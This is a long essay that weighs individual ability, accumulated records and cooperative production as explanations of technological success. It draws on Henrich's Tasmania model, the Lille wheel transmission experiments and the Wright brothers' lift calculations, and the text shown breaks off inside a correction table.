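# Intelligence, Record-Keeping or Cooperation: What the Apollo Programme and Other Cases Show About Technological Success

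## The three explanations and how a case can test them

Humans have built vaccines, jet aircraft and, in the 1960s, a rocket that carried people to the Moon, and no other animal builds anything comparable. Psychologists, anthropologists, economists and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about why, and their answers fall roughly into three groups. On the *ability account*, differences in individual cognitive ability are the main cause of technological success. On the *record-and-test account*, success comes mainly from storing what people have tried, testing variants and keeping what works. On the *cooperative production account*, it comes mainly from dividing the work among many specialists and fitting the parts together. The choice between them also matters outside history, because forecasts about AI tend to rely on one of the three.

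Apollo, the American programme that landed astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, has been used to support all three explanations. *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, by the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, notes that the height of chimpanzee culture ten thousand years ago was fishing for termites with twigs, and it still is, while humans have since gone from stone tools to spacecraft. It quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2006 listed footprints on the Moon among the results of the rise of human intelligence. But Stewart-Williams himself gives most of the credit to knowledge that people stockpiled and improved over generations. He argues that a clever person alone in a jungle with no relevant knowledge might work out how to find food but would never build a rocket. *The Secret of Our Success*, the economist John Kay's review of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book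 of that name, emphasises cooperation, arguing that thousands of people working together know how to send a rocket to the Moon, though no individual does.

These writers agree on the facts. They differ over which fact does the explaining.

### Ability and the cognitive niche

The fullest statement of the ability account comes from evolutionary psychology. Steven Pinker's *The cognitive niche* (2010) develops a term that John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced in 1987. Pinker argues that, apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Prey therefore evolve speed, armour and poison, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences. Both normally change at the pace of natural selection. Humans instead form a mental model of how a plant or animal works and invent a trap or a detoxifying recipe within a lifetime, while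 its defences need many generations to catch up.

Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters had smoked a burrow and dug several holes without success. One of them tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while his companions listened at the ground for the knocking. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at the first attempt. Some of the reasoning came down from earlier generations, as Pinker says, and the hunters improvised some of it.

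Pinker's niche has three parts (technical know-how, cooperation between people who are not relatives, and grammatical language), and he argues that each raises the value of the other two, so he does not credit intelligence alone. A speaker can share a useful trick and still have it, which gives people something they can trade at little loss and a reason to cooperate. Pinker still belongs with the ability account because, in his version, somebody reasons out how a thing works before language spreads it.

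Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a more abstract version, defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the power to steer events towards preferred outcomes across many fields without wasting computation. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could do this only in chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. He thinks this wider range separates humans from chimpanzees.

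### Record-and-test and the cultural niche

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, wrote largely against this school. They grant that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and working out what others think, but they deny that this is enough. In their view, nobody is clever enough to discover alone what even a simple foraging society knows, and people get by because they copy one another, often without understanding what they copy. This copying produces cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime.

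Their example is a bow. A small random change to the length or taper of a decent bow has about an even chance of improving it, whereas a large one will usually make it worse, so tinkering works better than designing from scratch. But when an animal that cannot copy dies, its improvements are lost and its offspring have to start over, while a copier starts where the last generation stopped. The copier doesn't need to know why the design works. If you notice that your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours, you can copy its thickness, its taper and the way he plaits the sinew. Even if only the plait matters, the better plait will spread as long as it reliably goes with a more powerful bow.

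Boyd and colleagues also argue against the explanation that clever people invent and everyone else copies them with little effort. Suppose the only benefit of copying is that it saves the effort of learning for oneself. Copiers do better than learners while copiers are rare, so copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, and their information passes through more people after someone first learned it by observation. Because conditions change, more of that information is out of date. Copying spreads until the harm from outdated information cancels the benefit of the saved effort, and at that point the population is no better adapted than one without copying. For culture to help, copying must improve what is available to copy. It can do so if small improvements accumulate, if people copy only when their own evidence is poor, or if they choose successful people to copy.

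This is a serious problem for a theory in which sharing only makes know-how easier to acquire. It is less clearly a problem in a modern laboratory, where managers can set the balance between reading and experiments without waiting for natural selection to do it.

In the later *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), Henrich and Muthukrishna use the term "collective brain" for a population whose size and connections set how fast it innovates. They add two more influences, the means of passing on knowledge (such as schools) and the variety in how people think. They also criticise what they call "Great Brain" theories of invention, with Pinker as an example. Part of their argument is that several people independently invented calculus, and several the telephone, which suggests that the ingredients were already in circulation. But more connection is not always better, because a population that shares everything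 at once may settle early on an inferior design and neglect one that develops more slowly but would have overtaken it.

Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, still give individual intelligence a key role in cultural evolution, since somebody has to invent the variants and choose among them. They argue that fairly weak intelligence can outdo any single genius when many people apply it over generations. There is a gap, however, between their evidence and the use others make of it. Engineers, unlike a forager who copies a bow, test on purpose, record the results and often know why a part failed, so whether the logic of tradition also applies to them needs to be tested against evidence.

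### Cooperative production

Kay's version of the cooperative production account goes back to the pin factory at the start of Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*, where workers who each specialise in one task are far more productive than any one person making whole pins. His modern case is the Airbus A380, with engines from one country, wings from another and final assembly in Toulouse. He cites the primate specialist Michael Tomasello's observation that you never see two chimpanzees carrying a log together. He doubts that economists have a good theory of this kind of cooperation. Aircraft makers don't build aeroplanes by holding auctions for parts, and no single boss works out the whole chain of contracts. Kay prefers to describe an aircraft maker as a collection of capabilities, including the ability to organise the others.

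Near the end of the same review, however, he gives the record-and-test account, crediting small modifications "tested by selection" for the shared knowledge behind supersonic flight and the Moon landings. This account is easy to confuse with the cooperation account. The simplest way to distinguish them is that records connect people who work at different times, while cooperation connects people who work at the same time. A lone clockmaker with two centuries of workshop notebooks has plenty of records but almost no cooperation, while the reverse is true of a thousand well-organised specialists attempting a machine that nobody has tried before.

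Some researchers also think cooperation came first historically. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that the foraging way of life made people depend on one another, and that this dependence created pressure to solve problems collectively and transmit culture better. In their view, the special mental abilities that other writers say caused human culture are largely a result of it.

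### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, first published in 2017, the philosopher Magnus Vinding distinguishes individual cognitive ability from the capacity to achieve goals. He was answering the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. If intelligence means cognitive ability, the claim is false, because a clever person without arms or legs would not escape from a lion. Hands, vocal cords, upright walking and a long inheritance of tools are also advantages. Defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals makes the claim true but almost trivial, because that capacity already includes the hands and the tools.

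The following argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Intelligence took people to the Moon, and this candidate (a person or a machine) has more intelligence than the Apollo engineers had, so this candidate could get there faster. The first premise is safe only if "intelligence" covers everything that let people reach the Moon, including factories and test results. The evidence for the second premise will usually be performance on cognitive tasks. Each premise is plausible in its own sense of the word, but no single sense makes both plausible, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

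Yudkowsky's paper uses both senses of "intelligence". Besides the definition by optimisation, he offers a deliberately loose one for discussing AI, "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains", and he rightly warns that no choice of definition affects physical reality. But a definition by results and a definition by origin in brains refer to the same thing only if brains supply most of what produces the results, which the other two camps deny.

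The opposite mistake is also possible. No individual could build a Moon rocket alone, but that does not show whether a team of less intelligent engineers would have managed it. Vinding calls the brain necessary but, for virtually all human purposes, insufficient, which seems right. He also thinks its part in human dominance is quite modest. That claim needs a separate argument, because a necessary and insufficient factor can still be the one that varies most.

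### Why "which one explains it?" has no answer

Yudkowsky illustrates a similar difficulty with an imagined debate about why humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees do not. One side divides the credit among separate causes, so any share given to larger populations cannot also go to writing or better brains. The other side replies that there is a "joint causal dependency", meaning that the causes produce the gap together. It argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

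A toy case shows what is wrong with dividing the credit. Score a society from 0 to 10 on ability (*A*), records (*R*) and cooperation (*C*), and let its technological output be

*Y* = *A* × *R* × *C*.

Because output here is the product of ability (*A*), records (*R*) and cooperation (*C*), it can't be divided into shares credited to each factor, just as the area of a field can't be divided between its length and its width. With *A* = 5, *R* = 4 and *C* = 3, output is 60. Setting any one factor to zero reduces output to zero, so each would seem to be responsible for all 60. If output were instead the sum of the three, 12, removing ability would leave 7, and it would be reasonable to credit ability with five-twelfths of the total.

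Multiplying the factors is only a guess at how they combine. Output might instead equal the lowest score. The same society would then produce 3, and doubling its ability to 10 would change nothing. Cooperation would be a bottleneck, an input that limits output however much the others improve.

A difference between two cases, however, can be traced to one factor. Suppose two projects both have *A* = 8 and *R* = 6, but one has *C* = 6 and produces 288, while the other has *C* = 1 and produces 48. Cooperation explains the whole sixfold gap, even though neither project would have produced anything without ability. Evidence can therefore show which factor differed between a success and a failure while the others stayed close, a comparison John Stuart Mill called the method of difference.

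An example from Stewart-Williams nearly passes. Plato and Aristotle were almost certainly more intelligent than most people alive today, yet most preschool children know that the Earth spins and orbits the Sun, and Aristotle did not. Greater ability can't explain the children's advantage, so accumulated knowledge is the obvious candidate. The example is decent evidence about what people know but weaker evidence about what they can build, because populations, trade and the division of labour grew along with libraries between ancient Athens and the twentieth century, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

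Most real comparisons have some defect of this sort, because able people prefer well-run projects and well-run projects attract money, so the factors tend to rise and fall together. The best cases are those where an event unrelated to the work suddenly changes one factor, or where rivals with similar training try to build the same machine at the same time. Even then, the answer holds only for the range the cases cover. For example, comparing two teams of excellent engineers can show that differences in management explain why one did better, but not what would have happened with mediocre engineers.

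### Apes and projects

The Moon example also mixes the question of what distinguishes humans from other apes with the question of what distinguishes successful human projects from failed ones. Kay moves from chimpanzees and logs to pins and Airbuses within a couple of paragraphs, and Yudkowsky uses the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence about what further gains in intelligence would bring. Either step may be justified, but each needs a supporting argument.

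Kay reports a study from Henrich's book in which toddlers and young chimpanzees took the same cognitive tests. They performed about equally on counting, spatial awareness and causality, but the toddlers were far better at learning from others. If that result holds up, it favours the cultural niche as an explanation of how humans diverged from other apes. It doesn't help explain why one rocket programme beats another, because the engineers in both programmes share this human ability to learn from others.

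Pinker, from the opposite camp, gives a reason for caution when he calls the adaptations to the cognitive niche insufficient for reasoning in modern institutions such as science and government. People who follow their natural social instincts inside an organisation tend to produce nepotism, cronyism and deference to authority, and he thinks they have to learn unnatural habits, such as openly criticising a superior's theory, before a university works. So someone could accept his whole theory of human origins and still think that institutions determine which projects succeed, or accept Boyd and colleagues on the Inuit and still think that Apollo depended on a few hundred exceptional designers.

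### What each account predicts

For the project question the accounts do lead to different expectations, at least when their holders state them without too many qualifications.

| What happens | Ability account | Record-and-test account | Cooperative production account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ablest people leave; files and workforce remain | Progress drops and stays low until equally able people arrive | Progress dips, then recovers as others work from the record | Little changes, unless the leavers did the coordinating or held a rare specialism |
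| Records disappear; able people remain | The able people soon work it out again | The technique is gone, perhaps for generations | The damage depends on how many specialisms lose their know-how |
| Coordination fails; talent and records remain | Able individuals find a way round | Repeated tests expose the mismatches, slowly | The parts work and the whole does not |
| Rivals race for the same goal | The team with the best minds wins | The team with the most informative tests wins | The team with the best-fitting organisation and suppliers wins |
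| Someone asks the makers why the design works | At least one of them can explain it | Often nobody can, or the explanation comes later | Each can explain one part |

The last row uses a contrast from Boyd and colleagues. If the cognitive niche explanation is right, some individuals figure out why a technology works and pass on that understanding along with the technique. If the cultural niche explanation is right, users will often not know why a design includes a particular element or whether an alternative would be better.

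A defender of any of the accounts can explain away any of these observations. When coordination fails, someone who credits ability can blame stupid managers, and someone who credits records can say that coordination is mostly keeping track of which part has changed. Either reply may be correct in a given case, but needing it should count against the account unless there is independent evidence, from before the failure, that the managers were weak or the records bad.

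Departures and deaths are the hardest events to interpret, because a skilled person takes away both ability and tacit knowledge, which is skill that practitioners have but nobody has written down. Boyd and colleagues recount that after an epidemic killed the older Polar Inuit in the 1820s, the survivors went without kayaks for about forty years, though they had presumably not become less intelligent. In a modern laboratory, the replacement's progress shows which was lost. If an equally able newcomer restores the work almost at once, the laboratory had lost ability. If the newcomer first has to repeat several years of failed attempts, it had lost knowledge that nobody had recorded.

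## Toolmaking without theory: stranded explorers, Tasmania and the wheel experiment

The epidemic among the Polar Inuit killed people and destroyed knowledge at the same time. A stranded expedition comes closer to separating the effects of these two losses, because capable people arrive in a place where others live comfortably and most obviously lack the locals' knowledge.

### Strain's expedition

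Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes how Isaac Strain, an American lieutenant, led a party of 27 into the forest of Darién, in Panama, in 1854 to look for a canal route. They were experienced frontiersmen with ample supplies, and they ignored the advice of the Cuna, who lived there. Soon they could not find food. When their fishhook broke they could no longer catch fish, and they failed to make the hooks, spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. Separate groups tried to signal to each other with gunshots, but nobody heard them. The Cuna used drums, whose low notes carry better through trees.

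The men repeatedly poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a toad. Most of them stayed alive on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six died of starvation or poisoning before a British survey team with Cuna canoes and guides found the other 21.

The comparison is fairly good. There is no reason to think that the Cuna were cleverer than Strain's men, and Henrich describes the men as highly motivated and quite cooperative, so local knowledge is the obvious difference. But the case against the ability account is weaker than it looks, because the men had so little time, while the Cuna had lived in Darién for centuries at least. Someone with plenty of food and two years to spare might well have worked out how to make a fishhook, but Strain's men were in poor condition to experiment while starving and recovering from toad poison. Their ignorance made them ill, and the illness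 then became a further cause of failure. Expeditions that go wrong also get into books more often than those that get through with difficulty.

Henrich adds that humans would lose a survival contest in Darién even to monkeys from another forest. But he also argues that cooking left humans with small stomachs, short colons and weak jaws. The contest would therefore partly compare digestive systems.

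Strain's story shows that ability cannot quickly replace local knowledge. It does not show how the Cuna's ancestors acquired the canoe, or whether reasoning contributed much.

### What the Tasmanians lost

Tasmania offers a much longer test. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, across land that now lies under the Bass Strait. Rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and Europeans began arriving only in the eighteenth century. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses archaeology and early European descriptions to compare the Tasmanians' toolkit with that of Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north. The Tasmanians had about 24 items. The mainlanders had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, several kinds of net and sewn bark canoes.

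Earlier Tasmanians had some of the technology that later Tasmanians lacked. Bone tools appear in Tasmanian sites at least 18,000 years old. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Warm clothing may have disappeared with them, since people probably used some of the bone tools to make it. Fish bones also disappear from the record, although Henrich mentions another explanation, that the fish had been inside seals that people butchered, and says his argument doesn't depend on fishing. Stone tools improved a little over the same period.

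Several archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians gave up fishing or clothing because it was not worth having in their climate. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and just as exposed to the sea. Its foragers also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed capes and leggings, and paddled bark canoes. Making a bone-tipped arrow took them 14 steps and seven tools, four of which they made only for that purpose. Tierra del Fuego also had at least twice as many people. This is only one comparison, but an explanation based on climate has to account for it.

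### The break-even population

Henrich's explanation is that isolation reduced the number of people learning from one another. In his model, *N* people each try to copy whoever is best at a skill, such as making bone points. The typical copier ends up worse than the expert by α, the copying loss, and β measures how widely results vary around that typical level. A few copiers end up better than the expert because they guess luckily or try something that happens to work. The next generation copies the best of them.

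Henrich assumes that the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the upper side. In a group with this distribution, the best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* above the group's mean. The next generation's typical level is α below that best person. Its mean is 0.577β above its typical level, because of the long upper tail. Adding the three terms gives the change in average skill per generation:

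Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero. Solving for *N* gives the break-even population:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The break-even population depends only on the ratio of α to β. It is e^6.423, or about 616 learners, for a skill with a ratio of 7, and e^8.423, or about 4,550, for a harder skill with a ratio of 9. The table shows what happens to each skill if the pool of learners falls from 5,000 to 1,000.

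| Skill | Break-even population | Change per generation with 5,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (α/β = 7) | about 616 | +2.09β | +0.48β |
| Harder (α/β = 9) | about 4,550 | +0.09β | −1.52β |

The same fall in numbers slows improvement in the easier skill and makes the harder one decline. This would explain how the Tasmanians could make better stone tools while they lost bone ones. Henrich puts their *N* at 800 to 1,000. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 people at European contact, leaves out the children, and assumes that men and women learned different skills. The lower figure also leaves out older people, who rarely take up new practices.

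The fit is only qualitative, because Henrich had no measurements of α or β for a bone point or a fishing net. He hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment. Without them, a researcher could easily conclude that a skill was hard to copy just because it disappeared. Counting the steps in making an arrow partly avoids this problem, since anyone can do it without knowing which skills survived.

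Ability is part of the model, even though the model looks like evidence against the ability account. People who are quicker to grasp what an expert is doing have a smaller copying loss. Population enters only through its logarithm, so *N* has to grow about 2.7 times to make up for a rise of one in the ratio. If better reasoning halved the ratio from 9 to 4.5, with the scatter unchanged, the break-even population would fall from 4,550 to about 50. Written instructions could do the same, and the formula doesn't separate their effect from that of ability.

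Henrich treats mental ability as constant across the species, which is reasonable when he compares Tasmanians with Fuegians. His model therefore shows what a change in population does at a given level of ability, not that population matters more than ability.

Less obviously, a larger β also helps, because improvement depends on somebody making an unusual mistake that turns out well. A thousand learners who all misunderstand the expert in the same way do little better than ten.

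### The argument over population size

Tasmania is a single island, and many things besides population could have changed there in ten thousand years. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared toolkits across Oceania, where many islands have populations of different sizes, and reported in 2010 that population size predicts how complex the technology is. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticised population-based explanations in general, including the one for Tasmania. They concluded that demography did not warrant much confidence as an explanation of the changes archaeologists see, and that a different explanation was needed. Henrich and colleagues defended the theory in a reply.

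Much depends on whether people copy the best performer. Some studies of small societies suggest that parents pass on 70 to 80% of craft skills, while other work suggests a far smaller share. Henrich had considered this in 2004. If people copy the best performer only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, his formula for the change in skill is the old one multiplied by *p*, so change is slower but the break-even population stays the same. The formula also implies that average skill never changes in a society where everybody copies their parents, even though the model assumes that copying loses some skill.

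It is also hard to say who counts towards *N*. Henrich defines it as the number of people who learn from each other, which can be much larger than a local group if neighbours visit often. This definition is sensible, but it makes counterexamples easy to explain away. A defender of the theory can suggest that a small group with elaborate tools had unrecorded contacts, or that a large group with simple tools was poorly connected. Either explanation needs separate evidence about contact.

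Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who sees what. According to a review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, cumulative improvement is more likely in larger or partially connected groups, as the models predict, and also when people can teach or talk. The effect of group size therefore seems real, but it is much less certain that it was large enough to cause the loss of bone tools in Tasmania.

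### Toddlers, apes and technical reasoning

If accumulation depends on people's mental abilities as well as their numbers, it matters which abilities those are. The evidence usually cited for social abilities is the 2007 study of toddlers and chimpanzees by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, which Kay described. Henrich cites it when he argues that humans are more inclined than apes to trust what they learn from others over their own experience.

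The toddlers did no better than the chimpanzees on physical tasks, but toddlers have years of development left, and adults make the arrows. The equal scores don't show that adult humans and adult apes reason equally well about tools.

In *The elephant in the room*, the cognitive scientists Osiurak and Reynaud (2020) argue that people can acquire and improve techniques only because of technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. Learning from others, in their view, speeds up the spread of techniques. They credit technical reasoning for people's use of tools such as knives and pencils, which turn an arm movement into a quite different mechanical action, and for the fact that only humans exploit wind, water and fire. Someone who wants to cut a tomato looks for something harder and sharper than a tomato, and can apply the same principle to a saw and a plank.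 Osiurak and Reynaud agree with Boyd and colleagues that nobody could acquire all the necessary knowledge alone, but add that everybody is clever enough to acquire each piece of it.

They also expect a person copying a toolmaker to be reasoning about the tool. A brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools*, fits this, although activity in that network doesn't prove that the learning depends on it.

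On this view, knowledge of how things work is mostly unspoken. Most people can cut bread but would struggle to describe cutting in physical terms. That weakens the evidence on the other side that comes from asking people to explain their tools. *Cultural evolution* (2021), for example, discusses a study of bow design among the Hadza, a foraging people, and takes it to suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. But a bowmaker who explains a bow badly may still have a good sense of how it works.

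Henrich's better example is the wood ash that cooks in the Americas traditionally add to maize meal. The ash makes the niacin in the maize available to the body, which prevents pellagra, a serious disease. When researchers asked the cooks why they added ash, the cooks said it was just their custom and not necessary. Nobody can see niacin, so a feel for how objects behave would not have helped them discover the benefit.

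### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested the argument in a laboratory in Lille and published the results in 2019. They built a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴, or 20,736, possible settings. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, while weights placed high and towards the downhill side give it a better start. These two effects conflict, so the best setting is a compromise.

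Each student had five tries at making the wheel faster. Five students formed a chain, and every student after the first could see the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which one in each pair would be faster.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. This closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' speed and the best possible speed of about 154. The average score on the prediction test was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth. Guessing would give about 3.3.

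In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before, and understanding again barely changed. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories mentioned both effects, and 18 were irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than others on questions about that effect and worse on questions about the position of the weight. Those who inherited a theory about position showed the opposite pattern. A half-right theory directed students' attention to one effect and away from the other. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues followed this up in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, where they gave people various theories about a physical system and watched which lasted.

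The experiment shows that a technology can improve while its makers' understanding stays the same, but it does not show progress without understanding. The students scored better than chance from the start. They also favoured balanced wheels and wheels with the weight high and towards the downhill side, which suggests some useful intuition. The understanding they already had may have helped them throughout.

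### The replies from Lyon

Osiurak read the Lille paper while he and Reynaud were writing their own article, and recalls in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that it was not very encouraging. A few weeks later they noticed that, oddly, "no difference" was never the right answer in the prediction test. The students could choose it for each pair of wheels, or say which wheel was faster. A student who assumed that the three answers were equally common would choose "no difference" about a third of the time and lose those points.

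The group built its own copy of the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions, each with four options that did not include "no difference". It also added a control group who never used the wheel. This time, in data collected in early 2020, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

The objection to the Lille test is fair, but it does not obviously explain the Lille result. If students in every generation wrongly chose "no difference" equally often, all the scores would be too low, but a weaker trend would still be visible. A more modest explanation is that the Lille test was too imprecise to detect a trend. Its margin of error allowed for a rise of up to a quarter of a point per generation, which would add up to a full point over a chain.

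In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues report another wheel experiment, in which understanding rose again and the chains converged on similar solutions. One would expect convergence if people rework what they inherit with the same physical intuitions. But simple selection would also tend to produce it, because participants in every chain were looking for the fastest version of the same wheel.

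None of this shows whether understanding wheels better helps people build faster ones, or whether handling fast wheels improves their understanding.

### Taking the understanding away

In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex varied how much there was to understand about a task. They recruited 900 people online and put them in chains of five, with 30 chains in each condition of each experiment. Some participants adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders with no mention of a wheel, but each setting earned the same money as it did on the wheel. A third group moved identical sliders with the payoffs shuffled at random among the settings, so they had nothing to work out and could only try settings and keep the ones that paid.

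In the original task, where the goal was a fast wheel, people tended to start with evenly placed weights. Such wheels always roll, so people earned good money before they had learned anything. The researchers therefore ran a new version with one heavier weight, in which the goal was the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom. The table shows the average rise in earnings per try from one generation to the next, in pence, when the best setting paid 40.

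| Goal | Visible wheel | Sliders, wheel's payoffs | Sliders, shuffled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast wheel | 1.23 | 1.61 | 1.29 |
| Slow wheel | 0.74 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

Earnings rose across generations even with shuffled payoffs, so improvement doesn't require causal reasoning, which clearly supports the record-and-test account. But people with the wheel's payoffs earned more overall than people with shuffled ones, by about 11 pence per try when the goal was a fast wheel and about 4 pence when it was a slow one. In the slow-wheel task, having something to understand therefore added about as much as four handovers of whatever happened to work, at 0.97 pence each.

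Even this comparison doesn't completely isolate reasoning. On a real wheel, settings close to a good one are usually quite good too, which helps someone who makes small changes without thinking. Boyd and colleagues' bowmaker relies on this pattern. Shuffling the payoffs removed it along with the causal structure, so part of the 4 pence may be due to blind tinkering.

The physical wheel gave no measurable advantage over the abstract sliders. This is awkward for Osiurak and Reynaud's view that technical reasoning is a special ability for dealing with physical things, separate from general reasoning. Participants who saw the wheel started with more sensible settings but didn't end up with better ones. The understanding they brought with them was apparently too vague to guide later adjustments, and the people with sliders caught up by noticing which changes improved the result.

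### From wheels to designed machines

A third laboratory, in Gothenburg, now studies the wheel task, and its team doubts that the task is about improving a technology at all. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes the task as telling reasonable weight placements from unreasonable ones, with each generation eliminating some of the bad ones. That seems fair, but much of engineering is also elimination, so this description doesn't make the wheel irrelevant to machines.

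Size is a bigger problem. A chain of five people made 25 tries, about 0.1% of the possible settings, and still got most of the way to the best wheel. A device with 20 adjustable parts instead of four, each with 12 positions, would have about 4 × 10²¹ settings. The parts of a real machine also affect one another. Saral and colleagues give the example of someone who adjusts a bowstring to shoot faster arrows, only to find that the bow vibrates more and performs worse overall. Each try at a large machine may also take months of work. Trying things and keeping what works can still succeed, but only if something narrows the search first, such as theory or testing the parts separately before assembly.

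The slow wheel may be the better model for a machine that has to perform near its limits. Its best settings were close to settings where the wheel failed to roll and earned nothing. Performance began to level off after about three generations, because people with a partial understanding could find the right region but could not predict which small change would ruin the wheel. The researchers think that further progress at that stage depends mostly on keeping lucky changes, and that it helps to have many people trying. This method is much less attractive when a failed change destroys an engine.

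People can, however, design machines without a finished theory. Henrich points out that people learned about thermodynamics from early steam engines, and only afterwards could engineers use thermodynamics to improve the engines. Theory may matter more for inventing new kinds of machine than for adjusting old ones. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, says it is still an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it. He suggests that continually producing new kinds of things may require more demanding abilities, such as setting new goals and reasoning by analogy. The wheel experiments tested neither ability, because the experimenters supplied both the goal and the parts.

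The wheel experiment also left out the division of labour. One person at a time controlled all four weights, so nobody could spoil a colleague's work by moving a part it depended on. Separate teams building one machine do face this problem, and even a perfect record of past settings won't solve it unless they tell each other what they have changed.

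## The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley: powered flight, 1899 to 1903

An aeroplane has far more parts to get right than the wheel in Lille, and a bad setting can kill the person trying it. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a small bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, built and flew one with their own money on 17 December 1903. Nine days earlier, Samuel Langley's machine had crashed into the Potomac River for the second time. Langley was the head of the Smithsonian Institution and had a government grant and a staff. He had worked on aerodynamics for 17 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*.

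Both teams were trying to build a powered aeroplane at the same time, and the Wrights had read Langley's book. Langley had more money and institutional backing, so he should have won if those mattered most.

### What the Wrights inherited

Wright and Wright, in *The early history of the airplane*, date their serious interest in flight to 1896, when the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal died in a crash. They read Lilienthal's articles, Langley's *Experiments in Aerodynamics* and a survey of earlier flying machines by Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who later became a close friend. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright (1901) estimated that Lilienthal's 2,000 or so glides gave him only about five hours in the air over five years. The brothers therefore wanted a glider that would stay up on a rope in a steady sea wind, so that they could practise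 balancing for hours at a time.

The Wrights copied Chanute's arrangement of two wings, one above the other, braced like a bridge. Lilienthal had balanced by swinging his body, but the Wrights twisted the wings so that one side met the wind at a steeper angle than the other. They tried this on a five-foot kite in 1899 and kept it in every machine they built over the next ten years.

The Wrights' 1900 glider balanced well at Kitty Hawk, on the North Carolina coast, but it lifted much less than they had calculated, and they got about two minutes of gliding practice instead of hours. For 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area and adopted the wing curvature that Lilienthal had used for his measurements, but the new glider also lifted far too little.

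### The lift calculation

The calculation that misled them was

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

Here *L* is the lift in pounds, *S* the wing area in square feet and *V* the wind speed in miles per hour. The air-pressure coefficient *k* is the force, in pounds, of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat plate facing it squarely. *C* is the fraction of that pressure a curved wing gets at a given angle to the wind. The Wrights took *C* from Lilienthal's table, which gave 0.545 at 3 degrees. They used the customary value for *k*, 0.005, known as Smeaton's coefficient. John Smeaton published experiments on windmills in 1759, but other people later derived the number from his work, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

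For the 1901 glider, with 308 square feet of wing in a 17-mile-an-hour wind, the sum is

0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds,

just enough for the glider and its pilot, who together weighed 240. In practice that wind would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds, at 3 degrees. Wright put the real lift at scarcely a third of the calculated amount.

The brothers soon settled on a coefficient of about 0.0033, and NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326. Since 0.005 ÷ 0.0033 is about 1.52, the old value overstated the lift by about half for any wing and any wind. But correcting it only lowers the predicted lift to 160 pounds, about twice what the glider produced. Wright gave three other causes in his lecture: he thought that their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, that Lilienthal's figure for 3 degrees was nearly 50% too large, and that two stacked wings lifted somewhat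 less than a single wing of the same total area. The table applies the corrections one after another, except the last, for which he gave no figure.

| Correction | Predicted lift |
|---|---|
| None | 243 lb |
| Coefficient of 0.0033 instead of 0.005 | 160 lb |
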